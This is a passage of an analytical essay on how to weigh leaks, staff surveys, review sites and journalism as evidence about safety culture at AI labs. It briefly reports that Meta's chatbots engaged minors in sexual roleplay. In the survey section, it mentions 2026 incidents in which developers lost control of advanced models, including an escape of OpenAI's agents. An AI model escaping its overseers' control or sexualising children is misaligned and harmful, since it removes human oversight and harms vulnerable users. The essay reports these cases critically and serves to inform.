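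Meta removed the passages after Reuters sent it questions, slightly before the report made them public. Senator Markey's office wrongly complained in a letter that Meta had not revised the guidelines until after publication. The timing of the removal suggests that the reporter's questions prompted it, and that Meta's own procedures had not already caught the problem. Stone said that Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about. The company declined to share the new version, so outsiders know much more about the old rules than the new ones.

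The *Wall Street Journal* had found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages. Horwitz had moved to Reuters from the *Journal* and told Hendrix that the project had spanned both employers, so the two stories were not reported independently. They still rest on different kinds of evidence, because the *Journal* story covered what the chatbots did and the Reuters story covered what the rules allowed.

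A policy also leaves out the argument that preceded it. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that New Mexico's attorney general, who was already suing Meta over harm to children, won access to chatbot records at a hearing in November 2025. Meta had called the request "entirely infeasible" so close to trial. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another copy of a Reuters story, describes Meta emails that became public the following January. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, had written that letting adults create romantic characters under 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Meta's global safety head agreed. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global policy, asked whether sexual conversations with teenagers were really what the company wanted its products to be known for.

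These emails are better evidence about safety culture than the leaked rules, because they show that safety staff saw the danger early and said so in writing. They are less clear about why leadership did not do more. One employee wrote that the team had pushed for parental controls and that the leaders of the AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". That is hearsay about Mark Zuckerberg, and the filing contained no messages he had written. According to a meeting summary, he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed", while according to another message he opposed explicit conversations with younger teenagers. Stone accused the attorney general, who chose which documents to file, of "cherry-picking". None of the published emails shows who wrote the passage about children in the guidelines.

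The programmer Willison (2025) understood why Meta had kept the document confidential but found it frustrating, because such documents are among the best available guides to how AI systems can be expected to behave. Outsiders can test a chatbot thousands of times and still not know whether a bad answer was an accident or something the company had decided to tolerate.

### Amodei's message about Gulf money

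In July 2025 WIRED obtained a Slack message in which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told employees that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would probably "enrich dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as writing that he was "not thrilled about it", but that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money.

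Other outlets only repeated WIRED's quotations, but later events support the message, because Anthropic carried out the plan Amodei described in it. Anthropic (2025) named the Qatar Investment Authority among the significant investors in its $13 billion funding round that September. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $30 billion round that MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, had helped to lead.

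The message was more likely leaked than planted, because a company preparing the public for Gulf investors would be unlikely to use the word "dictators". Still, its publication two months before the September round might have helped Anthropic by getting the criticism over with early, and the message presents Amodei as reluctant and honest. Nobody outside the company can be sure which it was.

The intended readers matter more here than they do for Meta's rules. Amodei needed to persuade employees, some of whom had presumably joined because of the company's principles. He may have stressed his reluctance for their benefit, but he also told them things that weakened his case. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, quotes him as wanting investments to be "purely financial", so that investors gained no leverage over Anthropic. But he admitted that the prospect of money in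 future rounds could give them "some soft power", and he worried that the largest sums might be hard to get without further concessions. Readers who saw only the line about dictators missed both the limits he proposed and his doubts about them.

The funding announcements list the investors but not what they received in return, so they don't show whether those limits held. As evidence on culture, the message shows how Anthropic's leader reasoned when keeping a principle meant giving up funding. In 2024 the company had turned down Saudi money, citing national security. A year later Amodei described a "race to the bottom" among AI companies for Gulf money and concluded that Anthropic had to make up some of its disadvantage. A leader could use the same argument to justify shorter safety tests, but the message was about funding and is not evidence that Anthropic had shortened any.

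### Two dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on safety, and Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever. The report relied on one unnamed person, and it was unclear what either man had allegedly leaked. The source may have been a sympathetic colleague, or someone in management who wanted to deter other employees from leaking.

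Aschenbrenner gave his version two months later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a document about the safety and security measures that future AI would require and, after checking it for sensitive material, had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. He said this was common practice at OpenAI. By his account, when he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said that he had earlier sent some board members a memo calling the company's protection against foreign spies inadequate, and that OpenAI told him this memo was a major reason it had fired him rather than just warning him. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

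On this account, Aschenbrenner sent a document to fellow researchers and gave nothing to the press, so "leaking" is a loose word for what he did. The dispute is about authorization, as in Pozen's mixed cases. If OpenAI's researchers regularly sent drafts to outsiders without asking, Aschenbrenner could reasonably have thought he had permission, though OpenAI could still point to a written rule against it. The document, the rule and records of how OpenAI treated others who shared drafts would largely settle the question, but none is public.

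He had obvious reasons to present the dismissal as punishment for criticism, because he was defending his reputation while promoting a long essay on AI and starting an investment firm. His account is specific enough for OpenAI to refute from its files, which counts somewhat in his favor, though companies often avoid discussing personnel matters for legal reasons. OpenAI directly denied his claim about the memo but gave no evidence.

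Two dismissals are too few to show that OpenAI singled out safety staff. Safety researchers may also break confidentiality rules more often than engineers because they discuss their work more with people at other institutions. The same uncertainty applies to the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026.

### The companies' case for secrecy

AI labs have good reasons to prevent leaks. A training method that took years of expensive experiments to develop can sometimes be explained in a conversation, and a competitor who hears about it saves most of that cost. Details of a lab's security would help anyone trying to steal its models, and full results from testing models on biological weapons might help someone build one. Aschenbrenner himself complained that OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely.

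Leaks can also damage the internal debate that a good safety culture needs. Executives who expect their memos to leak will write them for the public or settle matters by phone. Stories such as *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026) give any chief executive reason to write more blandly. Critics inside the company may also become more careful. Sinha and Clegg put their objections to Meta's chatbots in writing, and might not have if they had expected outsiders to read them.

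This case is much stronger for some secrets than for others. A competitor would learn little of technical value from Meta's rules on conversations with children, and parents had an obvious interest in knowing about them. But an employee who leaks makes this judgement alone, and may not know which detail in a document is dangerous.

### Measures against leaks

OpenAI has hired investigators to find leakers, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes a custom version that the security team reportedly uses to see which files or channels could have supplied a news story and who had access to them. It's unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

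Such a tool could narrow the search quickly. If 400 people could open one of the documents behind an article and 60 belonged to the channel where another detail appeared, perhaps only nine had access to both. But all nine may be innocent. Pozen points out that angry officials often suspect a betrayal when a reporter has pieced a story together from many sources, none of whom revealed a secret on their own.

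A tool for tracing leaks can discourage them without identifying anyone, as long as employees believe that it works. Suppose 100 employees of a lab have a serious complaint and 10% of them leak something in a year, which makes ten leaks. The lab then introduces a tracing tool, and the share who dare to leak falls to 2%. Even if the number of employees with a serious complaint doubles to 200, outsiders will see only four leaks, 60% fewer than before.

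A rise in leaks is just as hard to interpret, because it can have several causes.

| Possible cause of a rise | What else outsiders would expect to see |
|---|---|
| More discontent | More resignations and open criticism at the same lab |
| Weaker internal channels | Sources who describe earlier complaints that managers ignored |
| More reporters asking | More leaks from several labs at once, about products and money as well as safety |
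| Looser controls | More leaks of files that large numbers of employees could open |

OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous safety cases in AIWI's collection, and xAI for five. These counts would be a fair comparison of the two labs' cultures only if the labs had similar numbers of employees, similar controls and equal press attention.

Tracing leaks also changes what gets leaked. A specific detail can identify the source, especially if it comes from a small meeting. Cautious employees will leave such details out, which will make their complaints vaguer and less convincing. Executives with permission to talk don't face this risk. Pozen predicts that if a government cracked down hard on leaks, the public would treat most of the remaining disclosures as plants. If a lab traced leaks effectively, readers would have good reason to be equally suspicious of anonymous stories that flatter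 its leadership.

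## Anonymous surveys, internal polls and employer review sites

Leaks reach the public only when an employee decides to take a risk, so they do not show how common a view is among staff. The two dozen sources who spoke to Mills, for example, could not show whether one employee in ten was afraid or nine in ten. The number of signatures on an open letter can be compared with the rough number of people who could have signed, but the letter gives people who disagree no way to say so. A survey can go to everyone at a lab, including people with nothing to complain about, so it could show how many employees are content and how many are worried, provided that most people answer it.

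### What the silent employees could change

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, 200 of them answer an anonymous survey, and 120 of those (60%) say they are worried about safety. The share of all staff who are worried could be anywhere from 2.4% (120 of 5,000), if none of the 4,800 who didn't answer is worried, to 98.4% (4,920 of 5,000), if all of them are. The survey can't narrow that range without an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

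The same calculation works for any survey. If r is the response rate and p is the share of respondents who are worried, then:

lowest possible share = r × p

highest possible share = r × p + (1 − r)

The two limits always differ by the share of people who did not reply. The table shows these limits when 60% of respondents are worried.

| Response rate | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
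|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.4% | 98.4% |
| 25% | 15% | 90% |
| 50% | 30% | 80% |
| 75% | 45% | 70% |
| 90% | 54% | 64% |

The lab would need a response rate above 83% to prove that most of its staff are worried. Pollsters' usual margin of error, about seven percentage points either way for 200 replies, doesn't account for the staff who didn't reply. It is valid only for a random sample, and here staff decided for themselves whether to respond.

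Assumptions about who replies can narrow the range, but the estimate then depends on those assumptions, as it does with open letters. If worried employees were three times as likely to reply as their colleagues, the 60% would imply that 33% of the staff were worried, and if they were a third as likely, it would imply 82%.

A better remedy is to pick 100 of the silent employees at random and persuade nearly all of them to answer. If 30 of them were worried, the share for the whole staff would be about 31%, give or take nine points. Outsiders would learn far more from those 100 replies than from the original 200. But the organizers have to know who hasn't replied, which they can't in a fully anonymous survey.

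### Attempts to ask lab staff directly

AIWI has opened a survey to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI or Microsoft AI. The core survey takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. The questions cover whether employees know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for raising them. The survey therefore covers what happens to objections, which is one part of safety culture, but not how well the labs test their models.

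AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved its structure and questions. Ethics boards mainly protect participants, so the approval doesn't mean the respondents will be typical of lab staff. AIWI says it tracks no IP addresses, and it advises people to use their own devices and networks. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer.

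That anonymity makes it hard to know whether a respondent works at a lab at all. AIWI recruits through channels that give a first indication of who people are, looks for odd patterns in how they move through the form, asks trivial questions that only an insider should know the answers to, and removes contradictory responses afterward. A former employee or a well-informed friend might still pass. If 30 of 200 replies came from impostors who all claimed to be worried, they could turn a true figure of 53% into 60%.

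The second check also seems to conflict with AIWI's promise of "no metadata collection", because AIWI says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on survey completion. The two statements may be compatible if the promise covers only metadata that could identify someone, but a nervous employee might not assume that it does.

AIWI says it will not compare or rank the companies, and tells employees that they therefore can't help or hurt their employer by making it look better or worse. This removes one reason to exaggerate, but outsiders won't be able to tell from the results which labs have the problems employees report. Because respondents can leave out their employer, AIWI also couldn't calculate a reliable response rate for each lab.

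AIWI has a position on the survey's subject. In a separate campaign, it calls on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and rates how open they are about them, with a Coventry scholar among its partners. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes AIWI lobbying companies publicly and privately. Employees who distrust their company's reporting channels may be the most likely to know of AIWI and answer its survey. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

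An earlier survey had a similar origin. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) cited an anonymous survey of AI employees by a group called OAISIS/Third Opinion, and reported that employees either did not know of channels for raising concerns or feared retaliation for using them. One respondent thought that telling journalists anonymously might work best for urgent concerns. Another believed that going to the government would have broken confidentiality agreements. The brief left the numbers for a later publication, so the quotations show only that at least one person held each view. Its writers, who included AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, were trying to persuade Congress to pass a whistleblower law, so they had a reason to choose quotations about fear.

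*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a more recent survey by a firm called Movchan Agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% named fear of an industry blacklist and 40% named fear of losing equity.

The 82% includes respondents who had held back any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, so an engineer who didn't point out that a sales demonstration exaggerated a product's abilities would be counted. Someone who kept quiet once in five years would count as much as someone who does so every week. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than employees of frontier labs. The figure suggests that self-censorship is common in the industry, but it doesn't measure how often people at OpenAI or Anthropic keep quiet about a dangerous model.

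### The Gladstone AI interviews

The best-known earlier attempt to collect the private views of lab staff was a report for the US State Department, published in March 2024. The department commissioned it in late 2022 from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that wrote reports and briefed officials on AI safety.

News stories often mentioned that Gladstone had interviewed more than 200 people, only some of whom worked at AI labs. Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* lists company executives, cybersecurity researchers, weapons experts and national security officials among the interviewees. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* reports that some worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, but does not give the number.

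Gladstone did not choose its interviewees at random. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that the firm knew who the main contributors to the field were and had already spoken to many of them. It also sought out company leaders and people who doubted the risks. This is a sensible way to collect the full range of arguments, but it can't show how common each opinion is.

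Harris told TIME that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their labs would avoid catastrophe. These researchers had a reason to come forward that their colleagues lacked. One researcher said that their lab had a "lax approach to safety" because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their lab could not contain the human-level AI it expected to build soon. Gladstone named neither the people nor the labs, so no company could use its records to rebut a specific claim.

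The most useful finding Gladstone reported is that technical staff at many labs privately thought their models were inadequately protected against theft by a sophisticated attacker. Engineers can observe such weaknesses directly, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's similar complaint about OpenAI's security became public three months later. Harris also said that the people who follow the risks most closely are often the most concerned. This may be because they know more, or because people who were already worried chose to work on risk.

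Gladstone also polled a handful of frontier researchers in December 2023 on the chance that 2024 would put the world on a path to catastrophe. With so few respondents, the poll is even weaker evidence of what most lab staff believed than the interviews are.

### Glassdoor and Blind

Employer review sites have far more respondents than any of these surveys. Glassdoor publishes anonymous reviews and salaries, and anyone can post a review. Blind, an app for anonymous discussion among colleagues, checks employment by sending a message to a work email address. This keeps out most outsiders, but the message passes through the employer's mail system, which may put off cautious employees. Reviewers on both sites give an overall score from one to five stars and separate scores for areas such as pay, work-life balance and management.

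People with strong opinions are more likely to post. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* (Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, 2018) compared unprompted Glassdoor reviews with reviews from people who had to contribute something before they could read more of the site. Two of the four researchers worked for Glassdoor. In a sample of 188,623 US reviews, and after adjustment for differences such as length of employment, the unprompted ones were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five. Industry rankings also changed, with advertising above consulting in the unprompted reviews and below it in the prompted ones.

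Prompted reviewers are not a random sample either, so the researchers ran an experiment with 639 employed people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Some had to rate their employer to receive 20 cents, while others could decline. Without extra pay, two-thirds of those with a choice agreed to rate their employer, and their ratings averaged 0.6 stars lower than the compulsory ones. An extra 15 cents raised participation to 84% and left no detectable bias.

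In the experiment, ratings were more negative when people could choose whether to post, but on Glassdoor, unprompted reviews were very slightly more positive on average than prompted ones. Readers therefore can't correct a lab's score by assuming that only angry people post. Non-disclosure agreements also raise scores by holding back critics. A difference of a few tenths of a star between two labs could easily be due to differences in who posted.

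Employer review sites use "culture" to mean what a company is like to work for, so even a perfectly representative score would not measure safety culture. An engineer may give a lab five stars for its pay and brilliant colleagues while thinking its safety tests are too short, and a safety researcher may give a careful lab two stars because of 70-hour weeks. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in spring 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). A fall in its ratings that season would more likely reflect the layoffs than any change in how it tests models.

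The text of reviews may be more informative than the star ratings. In *Tone at the Bottom* (2022), the accounting researchers Dennis Campbell and Ruidi Shang found that the wording of Glassdoor reviews helped to predict corporate misconduct, even after they accounted for the ratings. But this method needs data from many companies with known violations. There are only a few frontier labs, and most of the practices that worry their safety staff, such as short testing periods, break no law and so leave no record of violations.

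### Internal polls

Companies also survey their own staff. They know exactly how many people they employ and can send reminders until most have answered, so an internal poll can have a much higher response rate than an outsider's survey. The public sees the results only if someone leaks them or the company releases them, and a company has little reason to release bad ones.

Meta runs a "Pulse Survey" of its employees twice a year. In late 2021, Varnham O'Regan and Toonkel, in *Does Facebook Make the World Better?*, reported from a copy of the results that 50% of respondents believed the company "makes the world better". The other half chose a neutral or unfavorable answer. The headline describes this as half of the staff saying yes, but a critic could just as accurately say that half of the respondents did not agree.

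The company chose the question, which is about the overall effect of its products. Someone could believe that Facebook connects families and also that its managers ignore warnings about children's safety. A question such as "In the past year, did you raise a safety concern, and did anyone act on it?" would reveal more about safety culture, and the answers would be more awkward for management.

The reliability of internal polls also depends on whether employees believe their answers are anonymous. From April to 22 June 2026, Meta recorded the clicks, keystrokes and browsing of its US employees to train AI agents. It suspended the program after private conversations and performance data became accessible to all staff. Meta told AFP that it had designed the program with privacy safeguards and had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Even so, anyone who filled in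 a supposedly anonymous poll on a Meta computer during that period had good reason to be careful about their answers.

Distrust can distort a poll even if everybody answers. Suppose all 1,000 employees of a lab reply and 400 are worried, but half of those 400 tick "not worried" because they fear that managers can trace their answers. The poll then shows that 20% of employees are worried instead of 40%. The limits calculated from the response rate don't account for this error, because they allow only for missing answers. Breaking results down by team makes tracing easier. For example, if only one person in a team of six joined this year, a manager can recognize that person's answers.

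### Questionnaires that the companies fill in

Some surveys of AI labs have no individual employees as respondents. For an earlier edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute sent companies questions about their whistleblowing policies, and each company gave a single official answer. The Chinese developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, declined to answer this part. xAI and OpenAI gave these replies:

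| Question | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | No | Yes |
| Can investigations start without management's approval? | No | Yes |
| Can people report anonymously? | No | Yes |
| Are there deadlines for handling a report? | No | No |
| Does the policy explicitly cover misleading statements about AI capabilities? | Yes | Not selected |
| Do contracts contain clauses that could deter disclosures about AI risks? | No | Yes, but only public disclosures |

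xAI's first four answers are believable because they reflect badly on the company. Its answer about contracts deserves more doubt. Almost every technology company binds its staff to confidentiality, and OpenAI acknowledged that its own clauses could affect some public disclosures. Former xAI employees could settle the matter by showing their contracts.

These replies describe written rules, and a company can answer every question truthfully without knowing whether its employees trust those rules. The institute could learn more by asking staff the same questions. If OpenAI says it allows anonymous reports but most of its engineers have never heard of the channel, that mismatch is evidence about the company's culture.

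### What a published survey should state

A report on a staff survey should describe who received the survey and give the number who answered, separately for each lab. "AI workers" is too vague a description because it could mean a lab's researchers, its sales staff or programmers at an unrelated company who use a chatbot. If the organizers posted an open link, they should say that they don't know the response rate.

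Readers also need to know exactly what a survey asked. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers directly about the chance of extinction, and the typical answer was 5%. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted the concerns of nearly 4,000 AI researchers by topic and found that most were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. The most frequent topic was malicious use, at 10.6%. Both results can be right, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still think first of fraud when asked what worries them.

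A survey's date matters because opinions can change within weeks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* presents a 2026 survey on AI and national security that closed before several incidents in which developers lost control of advanced models. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure that the incidents would have influenced the answers. A June 2026 survey of OpenAI's staff would predate the escape of the company's agents that July.

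The report should also name the sponsor, because the sponsor may influence the questions and who agrees to answer them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers suspected AI Impacts' funders, who had supported campaigns about extinction risk, of influencing its questions on that subject. The suspicion doesn't show that the results were wrong, but readers who know the sponsor and the wording can judge whether a question was loaded.

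No frontier lab appears to have published a staff survey on safety with all of these details. Suppose a lab reported that it invited all 1,200 of its research staff in March, that 900 answered, and that 540 said they had seen a launch go ahead with unfinished safety tests. If the answers were honest, between 45% and 70% of the research staff had seen this happen, depending on how many of the 300 who didn't answer had also seen it.

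## Authorized profiles and independent investigations by journalists

Reporters can go back to the same person several times and compare the answers with documents and other people's accounts. A survey asks everyone the same questions, so it can't follow up an unexpected answer or find out why a manager made a decision. Some reporters work inside a lab with its permission and on its terms (authorized access), and others investigate it whether or not the lab agrees. Many of the best-known works combine both approaches.

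### The terms of access

A reporter who wants to spend time inside a lab usually starts with its press office. The two sides agree on how long the visit will last, whom the reporter may meet, which rooms are off limits and whether a press officer will sit in on interviews. Serious newsrooms don't let a company approve the article, though some let it check quotations or technical details.

These terms affect what the reporter learns. A company will tend to offer articulate, loyal interviewees, and an engineer is unlikely to describe a fight over a launch date while a press officer is in the room. A reporter who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to be gentle. In *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, Cadwalladr (2026) reports that the journalist Karen Hao calls this "the access game".

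Hao's experience with OpenAI shows how a critical reporter can lose access. OpenAI let her spend three days in its office for a 2020 profile in *MIT Technology Review*. She also conducted nearly three dozen interviews with past and current employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts. The profile, as quoted in *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, describes "a misalignment between what the company publicly espouses" and how it operated behind closed doors. Hao told Democracy Now! that OpenAI then "refused to talk to me for three years".

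Hao's article was not flattering despite her access, probably because she did not depend on that access. Many of her interviewees insisted on anonymity because they feared retaliation or had no permission to speak, so the company can't have chosen them. But other reporters could see what Hao had lost by publishing the article, and outsiders can't tell how many of them softened their work as a result.

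### Attribution rules

Before an interview, reporter and source agree on what the reporter may publish.

| Term | What the reporter may do | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Quote the person by name | "Samuel Marks said" |
| On background | Use the information, and usually quote it, with an agreed description of the source | "One researcher said" |
| Off the record | Publish nothing from the conversation, though some sources let the reporter look for confirmation elsewhere | Nothing |

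Newsrooms define terms such as "on background" differently, so careful reporters spell out what they mean each time. Readers can look up a speaker's job and interests only when the speaker is quoted on the record. A source speaking on background negotiates how the article will describe them, and will often prefer a vague description.

Unpublished conversations can still influence an article. Ronan Farrow, who wrote the *New Yorker*'s 2026 investigation of Sam Altman with Andrew Marantz, said he had "frank personal conversations" with Altman in addition to those on the record. The personal conversations contributed to his impression that Altman was sincere in denying certain rumors, but readers cannot check those conversations for themselves.

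### How an investigation is made

Investigative reporters look for sources the company doesn't want them to talk to, starting with former employees, who have less to lose. They ask each source for names, messages and memos, and use what one person supplies to question the next. Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than 100 people, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, and Farrow said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the true number was well over that. Over a year and a half of reporting, many sources who had been wary of being quoted agreed to go on the record.

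Before publication, reporters send their main claims to the company and the people concerned. This is fair to them, and it also tests the claims, because the company can refute errors from its own records. Fact-checkers at magazines such as the *New Yorker* separately verify the article's claims against documents and with sources. Farrow had more than a dozen conversations with Altman, some of them during the final check.

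Lawyers also read the draft. In the United States, a public figure such as Altman can win a libel case only by proving that the publisher knew a claim was false or recklessly ignored signs that it was. The lawyers therefore ask what evidence the reporters have and whether they gave the subject a fair chance to reply. Their review removes careless claims, and probably also some true ones that depend on a source who would never testify.

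Farrow told The Verge that he had left out some material after listening to Altman's side, including things that might have been true but would have been sensationalist. If an investigation doesn't mention an event, that is therefore weak evidence that it didn't happen.

### Four accounts of OpenAI

Hao later wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical book about OpenAI. *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, came out the same month as Hao's book. The *New Yorker* investigation came out in April 2026.

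| Work | Cooperation | Stated sources |
|---|---|---|
| Hao's profile, 2020 | Three days in OpenAI's office | Nearly three dozen interviews |
| *Empire of AI*, 2025 | OpenAI declined | About 260 people, correspondence and documents |
| *The Optimist*, 2025 | Altman gave interviews | More than 250 interviews |
| *New Yorker*, 2026 | Altman gave interviews | More than 100 people, and internal memos |

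The totals are hard to compare because Hagey's figure counts interviews and Hao's counts people, and one person can give several interviews. Their sources also knew about different things. Hagey's included Altman's family, friends, teachers and mentors, according to OPEX Society's *The Optimist*. A childhood teacher wouldn't know how OpenAI tests its models. Hao's ranged from OpenAI leaders to entry-level workers around the world, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. To assess this reporting as evidence on safety culture, readers need to know how many sources worked on or near safety decisions, which none of these totals shows.

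The writers' sources also can't simply be added together, because they may overlap. Only a few dozen people saw OpenAI's leadership at close range, and all these writers had reason to seek them out. If the same 20 people spoke to Hao, Hagey and the *New Yorker*, the three accounts of a particular meeting would agree without being independent.

The cooperation helped Altman as well as the writers. Shortly before Hagey's and Hao's books appeared, he posted that he and OpenAI had taken part in only two forthcoming books, including Hagey's, and praised both authors for trying to get things right. The headline of *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025) describes him as having tried to discredit Hao's book. His praise shows that a company can publicly reward cooperation, but it is hardly evidence that Hagey's book is soft, since he could not control what she wrote.

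Publishers use the word "access" loosely. Penguin Random House advertises *Empire of AI* as the work of an insider with "intimate access" to Altman's OpenAI, although the company did not cooperate with the book. Readers can look for the terms of a writer's access in the writer's own note on sources.

### What reporters learn with permission

Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), about Google DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, depended on access from the start. In a passage quoted by AI Book Review, Mallaby says he "negotiated deep access to Demis Hassabis and DeepMind in November 2022," a week before the release of ChatGPT. He talked with Hassabis for more than 30 hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. His publisher, Penguin, gives a total of hundreds of hours over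 three years, including interviews with Hassabis's inner circle, detractors and rivals.

Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026) praises the book for its insight into how Hassabis works and its detailed, intimate portrayal of how the lab's inventions came about. Investigations seldom produce this kind of material, because sources who talk against a company's wishes usually want to discuss what went wrong, and few would risk their jobs to explain how a team chose its next research problem. Yet most of a lab's culture consists of such ordinary decisions. The book's weakness is that Hassabis had 30 hours to explain himself, while a junior researcher who disagreed with him may have had an hour or none. Interviews with detractors reduce this imbalance but don't remove it.

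Before Anthropic launched its model Claude 2, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* spent several weeks at the company interviewing executives, engineers and researchers and sitting in on product meetings. His article, *Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism* (2023), describes employees who were deeply anxious about what they were building. Because Anthropic presents itself as the cautious lab, their worry did not damage its image, and their comments are weaker evidence as statements against interest than they would be at another company. But they show that the fears Jacob Coxon's colleagues expressed in 2026 were not just a reaction to that year's incidents.

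A single formal interview may reveal very little. David Remnick, the *New Yorker*'s editor, interviewed Altman in 2023 and later said it had been "like interviewing a cloud". Altman answered mildly and skillfully, and Remnick came away with no firm sense of him. Farrow had much more time and could ask Altman about incidents that other people had already described.

### What they learn without it

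The *New Yorker* reporters learned of conflicts that no company would show a visiting journalist. Farrow described a plan, which OpenAI's leaders had considered in its earlier years, to let countries including the United States, China and Russia bid against each other for its most advanced technology. Some employees threatened to quit over it. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time. It thus in effect confirmed that the discussion took place, and only the seriousness of the discussion remains in dispute. Messages from the time could help settle that.

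The reporters also found gaps in the written record. A law firm's inquiry into Altman's dismissal produced only oral briefings, and a director who apparently wanted to vote against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company is recorded as abstaining. According to Farrow, a lawyer at the meeting warned that a vote against might attract too much scrutiny. OpenAI disputes this. If Farrow is right, even genuine minutes could mislead a reader who hasn't heard from someone at the meeting.

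Their central charge, that Altman habitually deceives people, is harder to assess. Marantz said they had found no single decisive piece of evidence, only an accumulation of small incidents. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), memos by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, had described many of these incidents. Both men later founded competing companies.

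Many small incidents can add up to strong evidence if the witnesses formed their opinions separately. But Farrow also said that Altman's honesty was almost all anyone could talk about after meeting him. Once a person has that reputation, colleagues may take an ambiguous remark as a lie. In one case, colleagues understood Altman to have claimed that he was a champion ping-pong player, but he was one of the worst in the office. Altman said he had probably been joking.

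Executives, investors and officials repeatedly told Farrow of sensational allegations about Altman's private life, often as established fact. He spent months investigating them and found no evidence. He says rivals were spreading the stories, and that intermediaries of Elon Musk had circulated dossiers whose claims did not hold up when he examined them. The number of people who repeated the allegations was almost worthless as evidence, so the number who call Altman a liar can't be enough to show that he is one. The charge of dishonesty has better support because some who make it describe conversations they took part in, and documents from the time record some of the incidents.

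Farrow had little sympathy for sources who stayed silent for years. He said many were rich or well connected and risked much less than the whistleblowers in his national security reporting. Readers might therefore hold an anonymous investor to a higher standard than an anonymous engineer, who could lose a job and a career if identified.

### What "many" employees can mean

In the Axios article of 24 November 2026, Mills wrote that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models. "Many" describes what two dozen or so unnamed people told Axios about employees in general, not how many of those people held the view themselves. The number of employees who hold it could be smaller than two dozen or in the thousands.

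Andrew Trask's LinkedIn figures from July imply that the two companies had about 16,000 employees. Suppose 300 of them had worked closely with the strongest models, and 60 of those 300 thought a safe release was impossible. Those 60 would be 20% of the best-informed people but less than 0.4% of the staff, and a fair reporter could still call them "many". The reporter could write the same sentence if 240 of the 300 thought so, which would be much more alarming.

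Samuel Marks of Anthropic said that concern rises with seniority, Fortune (2026) reported. If he is right, concern may be widespread among the people who know the models best, but a reporter with mostly senior sources would hear more concern than is typical of the whole staff.

"Safely released" is vague too. It could mean that the models shouldn't be released until researchers have done more work, or that they should never be released. Axios' headline, "models too powerful to ever release", suggests the second, but some of the insiders in the article thought the problem could be fixed. Other outlets changed the claim further on the same day. According to TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026), "some" believed the models should never reach the public, while Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too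 dangerous'* (2026) described the staff as terrified. Both repeated Axios' reporting and added no evidence.

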